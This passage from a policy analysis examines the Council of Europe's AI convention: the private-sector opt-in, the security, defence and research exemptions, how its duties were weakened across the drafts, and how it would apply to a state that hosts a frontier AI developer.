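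The clause ends by barring a party, in carrying out this duty, from derogating from its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, or limiting their application. This adds no new protection, but it stops a government from using the AI convention to justify doing less. It matters most in Europe, where states already have duties concerning abuses by private actors under the European Convention on Human Rights.

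### The declaration and the right to change it

A party must declare its method when it signs or ratifies. The Council of Europe's Secretary General passes the declaration to the other parties. A party may amend its declaration "at any time and in the same manner".

In the Explanatory Report, the drafters expect parties that choose other measures to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolves. The convention does not require them to do so. A government that had applied the convention's rules to its companies could switch to other measures by filing a new declaration, and the clause requires neither reasons nor a notice period. People who relied on the rules would then have only whatever national law remained.

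It's also unclear how much a declaration has to contain. The party must specify "how it intends to implement this obligation", and the text then lists two options. On a narrow reading, a government could write only one sentence choosing "other appropriate measures". But the Explanatory Report gives legal certainty and transparency as the reasons for the declaration, and other governments would learn almost nothing about the measures from such a sentence. Requiring a party to describe its measures would fit that purpose better, but the wording supports the narrow reading at least as well.

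### Is it an opt-in?

Hoxtell and Squire Patton Boggs both conclude that the American opt-in won. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, calls the same clause an opt-out. The Council of Europe's announcement of the treaty's adoption uses neither label and describes two ways of complying with the convention's principles and obligations. So does *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2025), a short introduction to the treaty by Marc Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting as head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

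The official description makes the clause sound stronger than it is. Under Article 3(1)(b), "other appropriate measures" must conform with the treaty's object and purpose, but they don't have to implement the specific principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI.

Comparing the clause with the two earlier proposals shows more than the labels do.

| | American opt-in, June 2023 | Conditional opt-out, early 2024 | Adopted clause |
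|---|---|---|---|
| Do the treaty's rules cover ordinary companies by default? | No | Yes | No |
| Must every party make a declaration? | No | No, only a party that excludes companies | Yes |
| What does a party owe if it does not apply the rules to companies? | Nothing specified | Appropriate steps on private risks | Measures on private risks that conform with the treaty's aims |

The adopted clause lets each party choose whether to apply the convention's detailed rules to private companies, but every party must address the risks from those companies' AI and declare how it will do so. A party can't avoid these duties through a reservation either, because the treaty allows only one, for federal states, as Ævarsdóttir notes.

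A government that never filed a declaration would break the treaty, but nothing in the text would then apply Chapters II to VI to its companies. Inaction would leave companies outside those detailed rules, as it would have under the American proposal, so "opt-in" is a better label than "opt-out", though neither describes the whole clause.

### Could a party do almost nothing?

Failing to file a declaration would be a clear breach and easy to prove, because the clause specifies what a party must do and when. The rest of the duty is much harder to enforce.

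A government is in breach if it declares that it will take other appropriate measures, takes none, and has no existing law that bears on the risks. Under the Explanatory Report, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. Few governments would meet all these conditions, since most have some law on discrimination, consumer protection or privacy.

A government could reasonably defend itself by pointing to such laws, provided it had first assessed whether they dealt with the risks. Another government could object that the assessment was superficial, or that a law written for human recruiters does not cover automated ones. Their dispute would be about the meaning of "appropriate", and the clause contains no list of harms, deadline or minimum measure to settle it.

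A government that relied only on voluntary commitments would have a weaker case, particularly where the potential harm was severe. It could reasonably cite the Explanatory Report, which expressly allows voluntary measures. Critics could reasonably answer that the report isn't an authoritative interpretation and that Article 1 requires stronger measures for greater risks.

The Conference of the Parties could not settle this with a binding ruling. Ævarsdóttir writes that it can identify problems and make non-binding recommendations, which parties should take into account in good faith. The reporting duty may have more effect in practice, because a government that has done very little must report that to its peers. So a party that did nothing would be in breach, but one that did almost nothing could probably defend itself and would face criticism at worst.

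### The objections

Before the last plenary, about 50 organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union, signed ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators*. Rotenberg signed as an individual. The signatories warned that the draft risked giving companies "a free pass" and asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors. In *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) argued that the challenges of AI were clearest in the private sector, giving as examples health care, hiring, credit and insurance, the same areas that the January 2023 draft had listed as essential.

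Public bodies objected too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had representatives in the EU's delegation, but on 11 March it publicly warned that limiting the treaty to public authorities and their contractors would contradict the treaty's own policy objective. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked that the treaty require states to create a legal framework against violations by public and private actors. After the deal, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions called the different treatment of the private sector "an important protection gap" and objected in particular that it allowed non-binding regulation. CAIDP was disappointed that the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which it said had the greatest impact.

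The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) approved its opinion unanimously in April. It welcomed the treaty but called the difference in treatment "a significant loophole", because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It also said the clause went against states' duty to protect people from private abuses, but this was an overstatement, since the clause's last sentence leaves that duty intact. Its complaint about legal certainty is stronger, because a person affected by a company's AI system cannot tell from the treaty what protection to expect, and must read the state's current declaration and then the law behind it.

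The Assembly proposed eleven changes to the draft, but none to the private-sector clause. Ævarsdóttir explains that reopening the compromise would have been unrealistic, and says the reporting duty compensates for the weaker scope. The Assembly instead urged every member state to declare that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies in full, and asked the Conference of the Parties to review how all parties complied. This could close the loophole in Europe one state at a time, but could do little about companies based in countries that chose other measures.

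### The negotiators' reply

European negotiators told Hoxtell that they had to accept a more flexible text to get a more global treaty. Otherwise, they thought, the United States, home to the leading AI companies, would stay out, and perhaps Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom would too. Rotenberg sees another reason to value American involvement. He expects the United States to influence whether the other observer states sign and ratify the treaty, as it did with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention.

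The reply is convincing that the United States would not have signed without the concession. The Americans had held the same position since 2023, and nothing in the record suggests that they would have signed a treaty that covered companies outright. Its account of the concession's benefits is weaker. If the United States joined, the treaty would bind its government's use of AI, but would impose only a loose duty concerning the companies whose presence there had made American membership so attractive. Even this depended on ratification, and Lamont wrote in March 2024 that it was difficult to see the US Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. The weaker default, however, applied to every party whether or not the United States joined.

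The reply also omits the conditional opt-out, which would have let the United States join without regulating its companies while keeping the stronger default for everyone else. The public record does not show whether the Americans rejected that version or the Commission dropped it to get a deal that week.

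## The exemptions for national security, defence and research

The United States secured the looser clause on private companies, but other governments also narrowed the treaty. The European Commission insisted on excluding national security, while American officials, according to Hoxtell's interviews, argued for covering it. Article 3 also exempts national defence and much AI research.

### Who wanted national security out

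Hoxtell traces the Commission's position to the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each of them. They prevailed, and the final Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes. They never gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate a convention that covered national security.

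American officials pointed out that any government might one day ratify the treaty. If it regulated national security, they reasoned, governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, would have to accept limits on their security services to join. With an exemption, such a government could apply the treaty to its tax office but not to its surveillance. The Americans also argued that if the treaty was to set a global standard, states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on national security grounds.

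The evidence on the Commission's role is good. A Commission representative told Hoxtell about the mandate, and reports from the time support that account. Digital Watch wrote that the Commission backed excluding systems developed exclusively for national security and defence. Squire Patton Boggs (2024) says it demanded exemptions for national security, defence, law enforcement and research, to match the AI Act. The Council of the European Union, made up of the member governments, opened the negotiations with a 2022 decision that also fits this account. The decision's legal basis is the EU's power over the internal market, which would be an odd foundation for rules on intelligence agencies.

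But the mandate explains only why the Commission could not agree to cover national security. The member states had their own seats and votes in the CAI, and if national security was their responsibility, they could in principle have negotiated on it themselves. There is no evidence in the record that they tried. They had already fought to keep national security out of the AI Act, so they were probably as responsible for the exemption as the Commission was.

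The evidence on the Americans is thinner. The point about keeping out abusive governments comes from one interview with a civil society representative. An unnamed government participant supports only the broader argument about global standards. In June 2023 Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* reported that countries were discussing a broad exemption for national security, but did not name the countries for or against it.

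The drafts don't attribute proposals to governments, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the American account. All four options on national security in the December 2023 draft allow some exemption or restriction, and none reflects a call for full coverage. The United States may have given up on full coverage by then, or it may have wanted strict conditions on an exemption all along. A disputed passage in the draft's preamble condemned some states' use of AI "for repressive purposes". This fits the reported American aim, but any of several delegations could have proposed it.

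The reported argument about membership also has a weakness. A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help to draft the convention can join only if the Committee of Ministers invites it (European Commission, 2025), so the ministers could keep China out whatever the treaty covered. The argument about standards is stronger, since a government can cite the treaty's exemptions as a precedent without joining it.

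### From a limited restriction to a general exemption

The chair's first two drafts excluded only national defence. The June 2022 draft allowed states to cite national security, among other grounds, to restrict people's rights to be told about an AI system, to receive an explanation and to have a human review the system's decision. Any restriction had to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The rest of the convention would have applied to an intelligence agency as to any other public body.

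The July 2023 draft still had no security exemption in its scope clause. It let states depart from the treaty's principles for national security reasons, but only as far as their domestic law and international obligations already permitted. The general exemption first appeared in the December draft, which offered options for it, and the final text combines parts of those options.

| Version | What a state may leave out | Condition |
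|---|---|---|
| Option A | AI used to protect "essential" security interests, including in intelligence work | "If" it is consistent with international law and respects democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Much the same as Option A | "If" it is consistent with international law |
| Option B | Measures that the state itself "determines are necessary" for its security | Consistent with its obligations under international law |
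| Option C | Particular provisions, where AI activities are "necessary" to protect essential interests | "If" the activities are consistent with international law |
| Adopted text | Activities "related to" the protection of its security interests | "With the understanding that" they are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions |

The adopted text is better than Option B, which would have left each government to decide what its security required. It is looser than Option A because it drops the word "essential" and because an activity need only relate to the protection of national security to qualify.

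The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" may matter more. Under Option A, a security service that used AI to violate human rights would have lost the exemption, and the state would have had to apply the whole convention to that activity. The adopted phrase can be read as either a condition or a shared assumption. If it is only an assumption, there is no stated consequence when it proves false.

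The Explanatory Report supports a stricter reading. According to the Council of Europe, exempt activities "must nevertheless" comply with the state's obligations under international law. Where those obligations apply, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. But these duties come from other treaties and would bind the state even without the AI convention. The exemption frees the state from the convention's own requirements, such as assessing a system's risks, documenting it and giving people a way to contest its decisions. Without these safeguards, people may never learn that an AI system has violated their rights.

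Hoxtell calls the condition on international law a victory for civil society groups, which had warned that the exemption could become a blanket cover for abuses. That seems generous, because all four December options already required consistency with international law. The groups did gain the reference to democratic institutions, which only Option A had included, but they lost the word "if", which would have made the exemption explicitly conditional.

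Under the Explanatory Report, the exemption applies only as far as an activity relates to national security, so a system that also has civilian uses remains covered for those. Regular police work is also covered unless national security is at stake. For example, the convention applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but a state may exclude an intelligence service's use of the same software to follow a suspected spy. The exemption also extends to any company that does such work for the service, although companies acting for public authorities are otherwise fully covered.

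The Commission reportedly supported excluding systems developed *exclusively* for security and defence, which does not explain an exemption this wide. Digital Watch reported complaints that the treaty's carve-outs were much broader than those in the AI Act. Some other governments presumably wanted a wider exemption than the Commission did, but the public record does not identify them. The Commission also reportedly sought a general exemption for law enforcement, which the adopted text does not include.

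A party may still choose to apply the convention to its security services, because the text says only that it "shall not be required" to. The EU seems unlikely to use this freedom. The Council of the European Union's (2025) draft decision on joining the convention states that activities related to national security are excluded from its scope.

### National defence

The Council of Europe's Statute already put defence outside the organisation's scope, so the defence exemption was not a concession to anyone. Article 3 of the final text repeats the Statute's phrase, "matters relating to national defence".

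The wording of the defence exemption became broader during the talks. The Council of Europe's January 2023 draft excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense", so the exclusion depended on a system's purpose. The later wording, "matters relating to national defence", could also cover activities around a system, such as procurement or recruitment by a defence ministry. The Explanatory Report gives no examples that would settle whether it does.

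The defence exemption also has no condition attached, unlike the security exemption. The Explanatory Report notes that international law still covers military AI, but Article 3 does not mention human rights or democratic institutions when it exempts defence. This could affect intelligence work, which many countries divide between civilian and military agencies. A government that wanted to avoid even the weak condition on security activities would have a reason to classify a surveillance programme as defence.

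### Research and development

No government had to push hard for the research exemption, which first appeared as a proposal by the chair in the Council of Europe's working draft of July 2023. The June 2022 draft had required states to ensure that "any research" on AI was compatible with the core values of democratic societies, and the January 2023 draft had no exemption for research either. The chair proposed keeping research and development outside the convention until somebody tested or otherwise used the system in a way that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

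Hoxtell describes the dispute over research as minor compared with those over companies and security. Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover the earliest stages of development, because companies and agencies could otherwise build harmful systems without scrutiny. Some also wanted mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. Government officials broadly resisted detailed rules on research because they feared such rules would stifle innovation. They preferred to focus on the use of AI, where they thought the risks to people's rights arise.

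Negotiators disagreed about the exemption. In the December draft, Option A kept the July wording. Option B put the words "and development" in brackets, so that the exemption might cover research alone and leave ordinary product development inside the treaty. An alternative proposal attached to Option B would have brought research within scope too. Option C exempted any research and development that complied with a country's own law, whatever its potential effects.

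The adopted exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is stricter about work after release than the July draft, which could have exempted further research on a system that the public was already using.

The final text is looser than the July draft for the period before release. The draft would have covered any harmful use of a system under development, while the adopted exception mentions only testing and similar activities.

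The exception applies when a test could cause harm, even if it causes none. Suppose a company tests a recruitment system on invented applications. Nobody's job depends on the results, so the test would normally be exempt. If the company tries the same system on real applicants and rejects some of them on its advice, the test could lead to discrimination, so the convention applies even if no one is treated unfairly. The problem is that the company running a test will usually be the one to judge its potential effects, and must do so before knowing whether the convention applies.

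According to the Explanatory Report, researchers must still respect human rights, domestic law and recognised ethical standards for science. The report adds that once systems from exempt research are available for use, they must in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A developer that expects to release a system therefore has some reason to follow the rules from the beginning.

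### A model used inside the company before release

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, tests it for two months, lets its staff use it for six more and then releases it. Suppose also that a floor for frontier AI developers requires them to assess risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, and that it copies the convention's research exemption but replaces human rights with its own list of harms. The convention would impose less than this floor on most of the company's work, because of its looser clause on private companies.

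The exemption would cover planning, data collection and training, since the model is not yet available and nobody is testing it. The floor would not require the company to protect the model during training, even though a thief who copied it near the end would have most of what the company later sells. Data protection and other existing laws would still apply.

Whether the floor covered a test would depend on how the company ran it. A test of the model's hacking skills on a sealed network would probably be exempt, and the company could keep an alarming result to itself. If the company connected the model to the internet, where it might break into other people's computers, the floor would apply. A company that ran no tests would remain exempt, so the exemption would also remove any duty to test before release.

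The six months of internal use are the hardest to classify, because neither the treaty nor its Explanatory Report defines "available for use". Giving the model to hundreds of employees arguably makes it available. But the Explanatory Report lists making a system available alongside supplying it, as a stage between testing and deployment, which suggests that the phrase means providing it to others. The company could therefore reasonably claim that a model it had not supplied to anyone outside was still in development.

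Even on that reading, the exemption would cover the staff's use of the model only for research and development on AI systems. If the personnel department used it to rank job applicants, the floor would apply, because this would be ordinary business use. If engineers used it to write training code and run experiments for the company's next model, that would be AI research. It would be exempt unless it counted as an activity similar to testing, and six months of routine programming is hard to describe that way.

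The floor would thus not cover the internal use that probably matters most to a frontier developer. A model doing this work might have access to the company's code, computing systems and next model. If it damaged those systems or introduced a hidden flaw into the next model, the company would have no duty to report the incident or to have assessed the risk beforehand. The July 2023 wording would have covered this use if it could cause one of the harms on the floor's list.

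The research exemption doesn't affect Article 25(2) of the convention, under which governments share what they learn about risks that arise in research. But a government can share only what it knows, and an exempt company would not have to tell it anything.

The company might also give an intelligence agency early access during these months. That would make the model available for use, at least by the agency, and so weaken the company's claim to the research exemption. But if the floor also copied the security exemption, a government could exclude both the agency's use of the model and the company's work for the agency.

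After release, the floor would apply in full, and under the approach in the Explanatory Report a regulator could examine how the company had designed and trained the model. The regulator could require a risk assessment and order the company to correct defects. It could not undo a theft that took place during training, and it might have few records of the model's internal use, because the company had no duty to keep any. If the company never released the model and used it only for its own research, the floor would never apply in full.

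## What the adopted treaty requires, compared with its drafts

The private-sector clause lets each state choose whether to apply Chapters II to VI to its companies, so how much that choice matters depends on what those chapters require. Most of their articles became looser between the January 2023 draft and the adopted text, though the follow-up rules in Chapter VII became somewhat stronger.

### The duties in Chapters II to VI

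Chapter II of the adopted treaty contains two general duties. Article 4 requires each state to have measures ensuring that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations. Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law, is worded more weakly, requiring only measures that "seek to ensure" that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice.

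Chapter III sets out seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Here too the verbs differ. A state must "ensure" that people's privacy is protected, but need only "promote" the reliability of AI systems. On safe innovation, it is "called upon" to allow test environments supervised by its regulators.

Chapter IV covers remedies for people harmed by AI systems. If a city refuses someone housing benefit on the advice of such a system, the state must have measures to ensure that the city documents the system and that the applicant can get enough information to contest the refusal and can complain to an authority. But these duties apply only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report each state decides what counts as significant. Also,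 a state must provide remedies only "to the extent" that its international obligations require them.

Chapter V consists of Article 16, the most detailed article in the treaty. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must reflect each system's context and the severity and probability of harm, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Chapter VI covers matters such as non-discrimination, the needs of children and people with disabilities, public consultation and digital skills. Under the same chapter, the convention does not reduce existing rights or stop a state from giving stronger protection.

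### From "necessary measures" to "adopt or maintain"

The Council of Europe's January 2023 draft would have required each state to take "the necessary measures in its domestic legislation" to give effect to the treaty. Under the July draft, a state would "maintain and take" measures in its legal system as "necessary and appropriate". The December draft already had the adopted wording, under which a party must "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". The phrase was not in square brackets, so the negotiators had apparently stopped disputing it three months before they settled the private-sector clause.

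The word "maintain" probably weakened the treaty little, though it has drawn suspicion because it lets a government point to laws it already has. Under the January draft, a state whose laws already did the job would have had no further "necessary" measures to take either. The loss of "legislation" is more serious, since a ministry can withdraw a circular far more easily than a parliament can repeal a law. "Appropriate" also gives a government more room than "necessary", which ties the measure to the result it has to achieve.

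The Explanatory Report justifies this flexibility by the diversity of the parties' legal systems and the wide range of settings in which people use AI. It adds that every party already has laws, courts and complaint procedures for protecting human rights. A government may therefore keep its existing rules, enforce them better or write new ones. It may also rely on case law, co-regulation with industry, or industry agreements that support self-regulation. The report also specifies that administrative measures can satisfy any reference to "measures" in the treaty, provided they are appropriate.

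A government must assess the risks and also check that its existing rules are "sufficient and effective" for AI as it develops. The drafters also describe the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights obligations as a duty to achieve a result. A government may use a non-binding code, but if people's rights suffer anyway, it cannot defend itself merely by showing that the code exists.

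The same reasoning explains why the treaty creates no new human rights. According to the drafters, its purpose is to apply each party's existing obligations to AI, and those obligations differ. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the Council of Europe's members, the American Convention binds several of the Latin American states that negotiated the treaty, and some parties will have accepted neither. Article 10 therefore prohibits discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", so it can require different things of different parties.

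The January draft would have established "principles, rules and rights", and included a right to human review and a right to know that one is interacting with an AI system. The July draft referred only to "principles and obligations", although it kept the right to know.

### Thirteen provisions in four versions

The table compares selected provisions. "Disputed" means that the wording was wholly or partly in square brackets. The last column gives a judgement of the overall change from January 2023 to the adopted text, and a few of these judgements are arguable.

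| Subject | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Adopted text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving effect to the treaty | Necessary measures in legislation | "Maintain and take" necessary and appropriate measures | "Adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures | Same as December | Loss |
| Safety requirements | Ensure they are in place | Appropriate measures to ensure them | Disputed | Promote reliability, "as appropriate" | Loss |
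| Health and the environment | Duty to preserve both | No article | Duty to preserve health; environment disputed | Preamble only | Loss |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Nothing | Duty to protect them, disputed | Nothing | Loss |
| Knowing one is dealing with a machine | A right, with a human alternative where appropriate | Same, unless obvious | Duty to notify, partly disputed | "Seek to ensure" notice | Loss |
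| Human review of decisions | A right | Procedural guarantees | Procedural guarantees, with a mention of human review | Procedural guarantees where the impact is significant | Loss |
| Testing before first use | Nothing | If appropriate | If appropriate, disputed | Where appropriate, and after significant changes | Gain |
| Publishing work on risks | Nothing | Where appropriate | Where appropriate, disputed | Nothing | Loss |
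| Moratoria and bans | Possibility of imposing them | Mechanisms for them | Mechanisms for them, disputed | Duty to assess the need | Loss |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Nothing | Nothing | Disputed | Part of the transparency duty | Gain |
| National oversight | Independent authorities, chiefly for risk assessment | Independent mechanisms for the whole treaty | Same | Same | Gain in coverage |
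| National reports | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Within two years, then periodically | Gain |
| Disputes between states | Negotiation, or a court or tribunal if both agree | Same, disputed | Negotiation or other peaceful means, disputed | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Neutral |

### Safety, health and whistleblowers

The January draft's article on the "Principle of Safety" would have required each state to ensure that adequate requirements were in place for safety, security, data quality and robustness. The equivalent article in the adopted text is called "Reliability" and does not contain the word "safety". It requires states to take measures "to promote" reliability, which "could include" requirements on quality and security. In the Explanatory Report, the drafters still want AI systems to be "secure and safe by design". Campaigners before the last plenary concentrated on who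 the treaty covered, but the change to this article could matter just as much for frontier developers, because safety requirements are what a regulator would most want to impose on them.

The January draft included an article on health and the environment. The chair left it out in July, and it returned in December with "health" outside the brackets and "the environment" inside them, which means the negotiators had provisionally accepted a duty to preserve health. Three months later the whole article was gone, and the adopted preamble only encourages governments to consider wider risks, including those to health and the environment. This is one of the clearest cases of dilution in the table, because the negotiators gave up something they had already accepted. The public record doesn't show who wanted the article removed.

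Human rights law fills part of the gap, since a system that kills people engages the right to life. But a duty to preserve health would have been easier to apply to a model that helped someone produce a dangerous pathogen, because nobody would first have had to frame the problem as a human rights issue.

Protection for whistleblowers appeared only in the December draft and entirely in brackets, so its removal is weaker evidence that negotiation weakened the treaty. The Explanatory Report mentions protection from retaliation as "one option, in some cases", for employees who report misconduct or challenge a company's public statements. The omission makes frontier developers harder to regulate, because the research exemption leaves much of their internal work outside the treaty and employees may be the only people who know of a problem there.

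### Human review and the right to know

The January draft would have given people a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The adopted Article 15 replaces the right with a requirement that each state "seek to ensure" that people receive notice "as appropriate for the context", and it omits the human alternative.

The final text is better than the December draft in one respect. The adopted article covers anyone interacting with an AI system, whereas a disputed phrase in the draft would have limited notice to systems that inform or take decisions affecting human rights. The drafters expect the article to apply to chatbots on government websites, but not where the use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the purpose, as in some police work.

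The right to human review of decisions disappeared earlier, in the July draft. The Explanatory Report still mentions human review as an example of the procedural guarantees that states should provide. It adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. This passage comes closest to the concern that people might lose control of an advanced AI system, but the report is not binding and the passage concerns decisions about individuals.

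### Risk management, bans and HUDERIA

The risk management provisions were weakened in some ways and strengthened in others. The January draft required states to give AI providers and users "effective guidance" on managing risks, and to ensure that they applied suitable measures and kept records. The July draft replaced the guidance with a requirement that states take measures themselves, and added testing before first use. The adopted text extends testing to significantly modified systems, which suits general-purpose models because developers update them often. According to the Explanatory Report, testing may include giving independent auditors access to aspects of a system.

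The July text would also have required, where appropriate, the publication of information about efforts to manage risks, but the adopted article requires only documentation. The July text would have made states consider how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Article 16 now mentions only severity and probability, and the drafters moved duration and reversibility to the Explanatory Report. Reversibility matters for frontier models because a developer cannot recall a stolen model that has been copied.

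Negotiation weakened the provision on bans the most. The January 2023 draft required states to provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. Under the adopted Article 16(4), a state must only "assess the need" for one, and only for uses that it already considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that has found no such use therefore has nothing to assess, and one that has may conclude that another measure is enough. The drafters want states to reserve bans for unacceptable risks and to have procedures for lifting the bans.

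Article 16 prescribes no method for assessing risks. The Explanatory Report refers to a methodology "with concrete and objective criteria" but leaves each party to choose its own, and a party may limit assessments by developers and users to certain categories of system. In November 2024, six months after the treaty, the CAI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation using it analyses the context of an AI system, consults people whom the system could affect, assesses the likely harms and plans how to reduce them. HUDERIA is guidance that no state or company has to use.

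### Follow-up without sanctions

Chapter VII sets up a Conference of the Parties, where every state that has joined the treaty has a seat. The conference discusses how states are applying the treaty, considers amendments and additions, makes recommendations on interpretation and may hold public hearings. The power to make recommendations was still disputed in December 2023, so keeping it was a small gain. The conference has no fixed schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when most of the parties or the Committee of Ministers request a meeting.

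The duty to report is the treaty's clearest gain over the three earlier drafts in the table, none of which had one, but its value will depend on details that remain open. Each party must describe the "activities undertaken" to apply the convention to public bodies and to address risks from private actors. It does not have to say whether those activities worked. Article 24 sets no interval after the first report and does not require publication. The conference decides on the format under its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, so a government that preferred vague reports could block more specific rules.

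The adopted treaty's provision on independent domestic oversight is only partly stronger than the January draft's. The draft already required independent authorities with sufficient resources and trained staff, mainly to supervise risk assessment. Article 26 extends oversight to all the obligations in the convention, but it requires "mechanisms" instead of authorities. The Explanatory Report allows these to be functions inside existing government bodies, as long as they are separate enough from the officials they oversee.

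Chapter VII does not let the conference penalise a state for breaking the treaty. The conference may restrict a party's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled that party for a serious violation of the organisation's own Statute, and the ministers can bring about a similar result for a non-member. Breaching the AI convention is not a ground for either. States must settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The January draft mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but only where the states concerned agreed to use them, so removing the mention changed little.

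### The defence of broad principles

The drafters say they deliberately wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them in rapidly changing circumstances. The drafting history supports their reasoning. The January draft defined AI partly by a list of functions, such as prediction and translation. By July the definition covered systems that generate text, sound or images, and in December the negotiators adopted the OECD's revised definition, which was only weeks old. Detailed rules built around the first definition might have needed revision before anyone signed the treaty.

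Amending the treaty would also be hard. According to the Explanatory Report, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a detailed rule that became outdated could stay in force for years if one government objected. The drafters expect major changes to come through separate protocols.

Broad wording also makes room for different legal systems. The change from "authorities" to "mechanisms", for example, accommodates both countries with a single regulator and those that divide the work among agencies for data protection, equality or particular industries. Requiring one model would have forced some governments to reorganise without protecting anyone better.

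Courts can also benefit from the treaty's principles. The drafters call them "purposive", meaning that each expresses the reason behind a rule, which a judge can apply to technology that did not exist when the treaty was written. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI convention may influence its judgments even though nobody can bring a complaint under the AI convention. Elsewhere, any influence depends on how national judges treat international agreements.

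These are good reasons for general principles, but they don't justify the weaker verbs. A duty to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine would not have gone out of date any faster than a duty to "seek to ensure" it. The diversity of legal systems did not require negotiators to replace the possibility of a ban with an obligation to consider one, because the January draft already left the decision to each country's own authorities. General principles also have to be reinterpreted as technology changes, but the conference can only recommend an interpretation, so each government ultimately decides for itself.

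### A state that hosts a frontier developer

Suppose that a state with a frontier AI developer on its territory ratifies the convention and declares that it will take "other appropriate measures" on private companies. It cites a consumer law that prohibits misleading claims and unsafe products, and the developer's voluntary pledge to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release and to publish a safety policy.

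**The declaration, Article 3(1)(b).** The state complies by filing it.

It is arguable whether the state has addressed private risks as Article 3(1)(b) requires. Consumer law protects customers, but if a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients harmed are not the developer's customers. The pledge deals with some of that risk, and the Explanatory Report accepts voluntary measures. Risks to democracy are harder to cover. A flood of fabricated election material is not obviously an unsafe product, and it may not be on the developer's list of dangerous capabilities. Unless the state can also cite an election or media law, it has largely failed to address a risk that the treaty expressly mentions.

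Article 1(2) requires the state to match its measures to the risks, taking account of how severe and how probable the harms are. If the state accepted the developer's pledge without assessing whether the developer's testing was enough, it has not done what the drafters regard as the starting point. It could correct this with a written assessment, but it might struggle to explain why protection against the gravest risks should depend on a promise that the developer can withdraw.

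**Chapters II to VI.** The state does not have to apply these articles to the developer's ordinary business. If it did, the pledge could count as a measure to promote reliability under Article 12, and the published policy would help with transparency under Article 8. Articles 14 and 16 would be harder to satisfy. Under Article 14, people harmed by the model, including those who were not customers, would need an effective way to complain to an authority. Under Article 16, the state's measures would have to "require" testing where appropriate, which a voluntary pledge does not do. Applying the chapters would therefore probably add a complaints procedure and some compulsory testing, but the state would still decide which tests were appropriate and what counted as passing.

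Under Article 3(1)(a), if ministries use the developer's model, the whole convention applies to that use. Consumer law does not normally govern a ministry's decisions about benefits or visas, and the pledge does not cover them. A government that had prepared only for the private sector would be in breach, more clearly than anywhere else in the example.

**Reporting, Article 24.** The state can comply with a short, accurate report on the consumer law and the pledge.

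In the adopted text, Article 25 on information sharing includes a reference to the private sector that the December draft lacked. But parties exchange information only "as appropriate", so a state would comply even if the developer had told it little.

**Independent oversight (Article 26).** Each party, including one that has chosen other measures, must have an independent body oversee compliance with the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". The consumer regulator could do this for the consumer law. But if the pledge is one of the state's measures, an independent body with the necessary powers and technical expertise should check it too, and a typical consumer regulator has no staff who can judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities. The state might answer that the article concerns its own obligations and not the developer's promises, and the wording allows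 that reading.

The state could probably come into compliance without legislating on frontier AI, and the developer would still have no legal duty to test its models. The state would need to assess the risks, cite some additional laws on elections or computer crime, widen a regulator's responsibilities and issue rules to its ministries.

### The August 2026 mapping

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion about the treaty's text in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They surveyed rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, in 19 countries and the EU, choosing jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. From the original legal texts, they recorded rules on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

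Schwab and colleagues included an instrument only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or contained provisions on risks specific to such models. The convention did not qualify. It uses the OECD's general definition of an AI system, its text mentions neither loss of control nor help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Article 16 applies to AI systems in general. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the treaty gained no duty directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

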